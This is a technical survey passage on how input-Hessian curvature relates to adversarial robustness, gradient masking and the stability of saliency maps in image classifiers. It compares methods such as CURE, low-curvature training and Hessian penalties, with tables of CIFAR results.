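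For the second premise, they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples for 20 epochs (passes through the data). The Hessian eigenvalues, which they estimated from gradient differences over a finite step, fell sharply. Under attacks with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, accuracy before fine-tuning was 38.0% with a one-step attack and 0.2% with a 20-step attack. After fine-tuning, it was 61.0% and 56.9%. One gradient step finds the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of a linear function, so the smaller gap between the two attacks also suggests a more linear loss.

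The third premise rests on a quadratic approximation. Suppose the network misclassifies an input once its loss has risen by c. If the gradient has length g and the largest Hessian eigenvalue is ν, the distance to that point is at least

(√(g² + 2νc) − g) / ν

This has the same form as the certified radius r1, but it is only an estimate because ν describes the curvature at a single input. With g = c = 1, the estimate falls from 1 at zero curvature to 0.73 at ν = 1 and 0.33 at ν = 12. It also falls as g grows.

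### Penalising curvature directly

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the conclusion with CURE, which fine-tunes an ordinary network with the penalty

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where ℓ is the loss and z is the sign of its gradient, scaled to length 1. The step h is 1.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, long enough to include some of the gradient's jumps at ReLU kinks. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, with attacks of 20 steps and ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. WideResNet is a wider residual network:

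| Network | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training without minimising the loss on perturbed images. Each training step takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for adversarial training against a strong attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap in robustness comes from higher-order effects or imperfect settings.

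Penalising curvature in a single direction could leave it high in others. Mustafa and colleagues found that the Hessian's effect along the gradient is often much smaller than its operator norm. However, the estimated Frobenius norm of the whole Hessian also fell during CURE training.

Mustafa and colleagues penalise both the gradient norm and the Hessian's operator norm for every margin. They tested small convolutional networks with two 50-step attacks, each restarted ten times. On handwritten digits, the combined penalty, a gradient penalty alone and adversarial training performed similarly up to a perturbation size of 4, and the combined penalty did best above that. On Fashion-MNIST, the combined penalty outperformed the gradient penalty, but adversarial training was better than the combined penalty up to size 4. The digit comparison does not isolate the Hessian's effect, because tuning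 also gave the two penalty methods different gradient-penalty weights, 0.02 and 0.2.

### Low curvature with a large gradient

A linear margin has no curvature but is still easy to attack if it is steep. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) divides the Hessian norm by the gradient norm to separate curvature from steepness. Multiplying a function by a constant doesn't change this normalised curvature.

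For a chain of single-input functions, the normalised curvature is at most the sum of the layers' own normalised curvatures, each multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. In tanh(tanh(x)) at x = 0.5, the inner tanh contributes 0.924 and the outer one 0.864 × 0.786 ≈ 0.679. Their sum, 1.603, equals the chain's normalised curvature because both functions bend the same way. The formula printed in the paper also multiplies by each layer's own slope, which gives 1.279, too low to be an upper bound. The training method doesn't depend on this product.

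That method replaces ReLU with a centred softplus, log((1 + e^(βz))/2) / β, and penalises its sharpness β, which the network learns. As β falls to zero, this function approaches the line z/2, whereas ordinary softplus grows without limit. The method also fixes the norms of the convolutions at 1 and penalises the scaling in BatchNorm. It takes 1.6 times as long as standard training, compared with about five times for CURE or adversarial training.

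The table compares ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. The derivatives are those of the loss, averaged over test images, and the attack has an ℓ2 limit of 0.2:

| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy, % | Attacked, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4 | 16.1 |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.2 | 17.7 |
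| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4 | 16.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2 | 38.1 |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3 | 42.7 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0 | 45.0 |

Low curvature alone raised accuracy under attack by only 1.6 points, although the Hessian norm fell by a factor of five. A gradient penalty alone raised accuracy by 22 points, and adding low curvature to the penalty raised it by another 4.6 points. Lower curvature therefore seems to help mainly once the gradient is small.

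These results also weaken the evidence from CURE that lower curvature makes networks more robust. The CURE network had the same gradient norm as the network trained with a gradient penalty and nearly the same accuracy under attack, so its smaller gradient could explain most of its robustness. The two penalties should be linked because the Jacobian appears twice in the loss Hessian of a ReLU network, so reducing the Jacobian lowers both the gradient and the curvature.

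The Hessian norm at a single input can also be a poor predictor of how the loss changes at the attack distance. The ordinary network in this experiment approximates ReLU with a very sharp softplus, β = 1,000. If its average Hessian norm held over a step of 0.2, the second-order term could raise the loss by ½ × 6,062 × 0.2² ≈ 121, which is implausibly large. Much of the measured curvature probably comes from narrow bends, and smoothing them may have little effect on the loss farther from the input.

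### Gradient masking

A defence can also make gradients uninformative without moving the decision boundary, which is called gradient masking. For example, the margin f(x) = 1 − 5x is zero at x = 0.2, so the boundary is 0.2 away from the input x = 0. At that input, the two-class loss log(1 + e^(−f)) has a slope of 1.34 and a second derivative of 4.9. Multiplying the margin by 20 leaves the boundary where it was but reduces the slope of the loss to 0.0000002 and its second derivative to 0.00002. The loss is now almost flat at x = 0 even though the margin is 20 times as steep, so an attack that follows the loss gradient may fail while one that follows the scores still works. Mustafa and colleagues use two attacks, one of which follows score differences for this reason.

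Masking can also occur when a small gradient at the input grows quickly nearby. Srinivas and colleagues prove that if the normalised curvature is at most C, the gradient norm can grow by at most a factor of e^(Cr) over a distance r. For C = 25, this factor is 1.3 at a distance of 0.01 but almost 150 at 0.2. The lowest average curvature in the table is 25, and the maximum is at least as high, so the result guarantees little at the attack distance.

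Further attacks provide evidence against gradient masking in CURE. Increasing the attack on the WideResNet from 20 steps to 100 lowered its accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. An attack that uses outputs instead of gradients left accuracy at 44.5%. If the gradients had been misleading, this attack should have lowered accuracy more than the gradient-based one did.

Srinivas and colleagues also ran a stronger gradient attack and a gradient-free one, and the gradient attack was more effective against every network. Under that attack, accuracy was 23.7% for the network trained for low curvature alone, 52.5% for low curvature with a gradient penalty, and 55.2% for adversarial training. CURE combined with a gradient penalty did best, at 60.8%, though its accuracy without an attack was 2.5 points below the standard network's. These checks make masking unlikely as the main explanation, but they can't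 rule out the existence of a more effective attack.

### The cost in accuracy

Scores have to change between images of different classes, so a strong enough smoothness penalty will reduce accuracy. CURE lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ResNet-18 by 13.7 points. The low-curvature networks lost almost no accuracy on CIFAR-100, but Srinivas and colleagues chose the largest penalties that did not reduce accuracy, and tested much smaller perturbations. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on a CIFAR image allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, almost nine times their limit of 0.2. Their results show that some curvature is unnecessary for accurate predictions, but not that networks can become robust to larger perturbations without losing accuracy.

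### How sharply the activation function should bend

In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (March 2026), Yu, Su and Zhu varied the largest second derivative of the activation function, max |σ''|, in adversarially trained networks. They used softplus, Swish and a third related function, each with an adjustable sharpness. Robustness to AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 was highest when max |σ''| was between 4 and 10, so lower curvature was not always better. When max |σ''| was below 15, the three functions gave almost the same robustness at equal values of max |σ''|.

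The same range was best for two architectures, three adversarial training methods, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18:

| Activation function | max \|σ''\| | Accuracy, % | Attacked, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.4 | 43.1 |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.5 | 48.1 |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.9 | 51.7 |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.2 | 51.4 |
| Sharpened softplus | 7 | 86.7 | 54.6 |
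| Sharpened Swish | 7 | 87.2 | 54.8 |

Yu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so small differences may be noise. Factors other than the maximum bend also matter, since ELU did much worse than GELU despite similar values.

Their explanation concerns the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. Its diagonal entries were smallest in the same range of 4 to 10, which they link to better generalisation. But they measured this in networks trained without adversarial examples. Their formula for these entries also omits mixed derivatives between units in the same layer, so it is exact only for networks with at most two hidden layers.

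The input Hessian, which Yu and colleagues did not measure, also contains σ'', multiplied by each unit's influence and input direction. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) shows that rescaling the weights and biases can exactly compensate for a change in softplus sharpness, so max |σ''| does not determine the input Hessian. For example, softplus has a maximum second derivative of 7 with β = 28 and 0.25 with β = 1. But a unit with β = 1 computes the same function as one with β = 28 if the network multiplies its pre-activation by 28 and divides its output by 28, so all derivatives with respect to the input are also the same.

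In practice, training does not make this adjustment. Dombrowski and colleagues found similar weight norms in networks trained with different values of β, so the sharpness affects which function the network learns. The best range that Yu and colleagues found is useful for choosing an activation function for adversarial training, but it doesn't show that networks need a certain amount of input curvature to be robust.

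### How fast an explanation can change

A saliency map shows how much each pixel matters for a prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the predicted class's score. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to an image can turn its map into an arbitrary target pattern while leaving the scores nearly unchanged.

A bound on the Hessian's norm limits this kind of manipulation. If the norm is at most H* along a path between two inputs, the gradient changes by at most H* times the length of the path. In the running example, f(x) = tanh(x1 + x2) − 0.5 tanh(x1 − x2), the curvature constant H* is 1.540, so a step of length 0.1 from (0.5, 0) can change the gradient by at most 0.154, or 12% of its length. A step of that size along (1, 1) changes it by 0.151.

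Dombrowski and colleagues bound the Hessian's Frobenius norm using the Frobenius norms of the weight matrices and the maximum slope and bend of the activation function. The bound suggests that explanations can be stabilised by weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, or by a smoother activation function. They also penalise the Hessian's norm directly, estimating its square as the average of ‖Hv‖² over random Gaussian vectors v. A single vector per image gave an average error of about 6%.

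They tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with networks of four convolutional and two dense layers. The table gives the correlation between the gradient maps of an image before and after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above, except that the last two only strengthen the Hessian penalty:

| Network | Accuracy, % | Hessian norm | Correlation of maps |
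|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.8 | – | 0.32 |
| With weight decay | 88.6 | – | 0.45 |
| With softplus, β = 10 | 88.8 | 92 | 0.49 |
| With Hessian penalty, weight 10⁻⁶ | 88.2 | 18 | 0.73 |
| Penalty weight 10⁻⁴ | 86.5 | 3.1 | 0.88 |
| Penalty weight 10⁻² | 82.7 | 0.41 | 0.90 |

A moderate Hessian penalty made the maps much more stable with little loss of accuracy. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy by almost four points more than the moderate one and barely improved the correlation further. Other explanation methods also became more stable. For integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82.

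These tests used random noise, although the bound also covers deliberate manipulation. The difference matters when only a few Hessian eigenvalues are large, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed for the loss. In the extreme case of a rank-one Hessian on CIFAR's 3,072 inputs, a perturbation along the eigenvector with the nonzero eigenvalue changes the gradient about √3,072 ≈ 55 times as much as typical noise of the same length, as long as the quadratic approximation holds. Srinivas and colleagues also used random noise when they found low-curvature networks had gradients about ten times as stable as ordinary ones. Neither test shows how well the maps would withstand an optimised attack.

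Stability also doesn't make a map informative. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, however poor its predictions are.

### Using the Hessian in an explanation

One can also include the Hessian in the explanation itself. Singla and colleagues look for the perturbation Δ that most increases the loss, subtracting a penalty of λ‖Δ‖² to keep it small. With the linear approximation of the loss, the solution is a multiple of the gradient g. With the quadratic one, it is

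Δ = (2λI − H)⁻¹ g

provided that λ exceeds half the largest eigenvalue of H. The two solutions have the same direction whenever g is an eigenvector of H. For a ReLU network with two classes this is always true, so the Hessian then adds nothing to the map.

With many classes, how much the first-order and second-order maps differ depends on the network's confidence. Singla and colleagues compared the two maps for ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The maps were almost identical when the network was confident and often clearly different when it was not. They conjecture that the second-order map is more faithful in uncertain cases, but a difference between the maps doesn't show which one is better. Because ResNet-50 uses ReLU, the Hessian here contains only curvature from the softmax.

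The Hessian's off-diagonal entries provide information that a gradient map cannot. Entry (i, j) gives the rate at which the effect of pixel i changes with pixel j, and is zero if the two contribute independently. *H-Sets* (2026) uses these entries to find groups of interacting pixels:

1. A separate model divides the image into segments, and integrated gradients select the most important pixel in a segment.
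2. The method computes that pixel's row of the Hessian and adds every pixel whose entry exceeds a threshold.
3. It repeats step 2 from the new pixels until the group reaches a size limit.
4. It scores the group by adding up directional gradients along a path from a blank image.

Like SmoothHess, the method has to smooth ReLU networks first, so the groups it finds depend partly on the smoothing. In tests with ResNet on ImageNet, it took about 16 seconds per image, compared with 2.2 seconds for the second-order maps of Singla and colleagues and 0.2 for integrated gradients.

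*H-Sets* reports that its scores correlate more strongly with the effect of removing pixels than those of the other methods it tested. It also checks whether the segmentation hides a network's reliance on irrelevant features. The test classifier was trained on digit images in which a patch revealed the class, and the method correctly highlighted the patch. However, the paper wrongly claims that the group scores never add up to more than the change in the output. They can, because the scores use absolute values. For x1 − x2, moving both inputs from 0 to 1 leaves the output unchanged, yet the pair receives a positive score.

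Penalising the Hessian to stabilise gradient maps also limits the interactions that a Hessian-based method can find, because no entry of the matrix can exceed its Frobenius norm. In the networks of Dombrowski and colleagues, the middle penalty reduced the average norm from 92 to 3.1. The explanations are more stable partly because the network combines pixels in a simpler way near each image.
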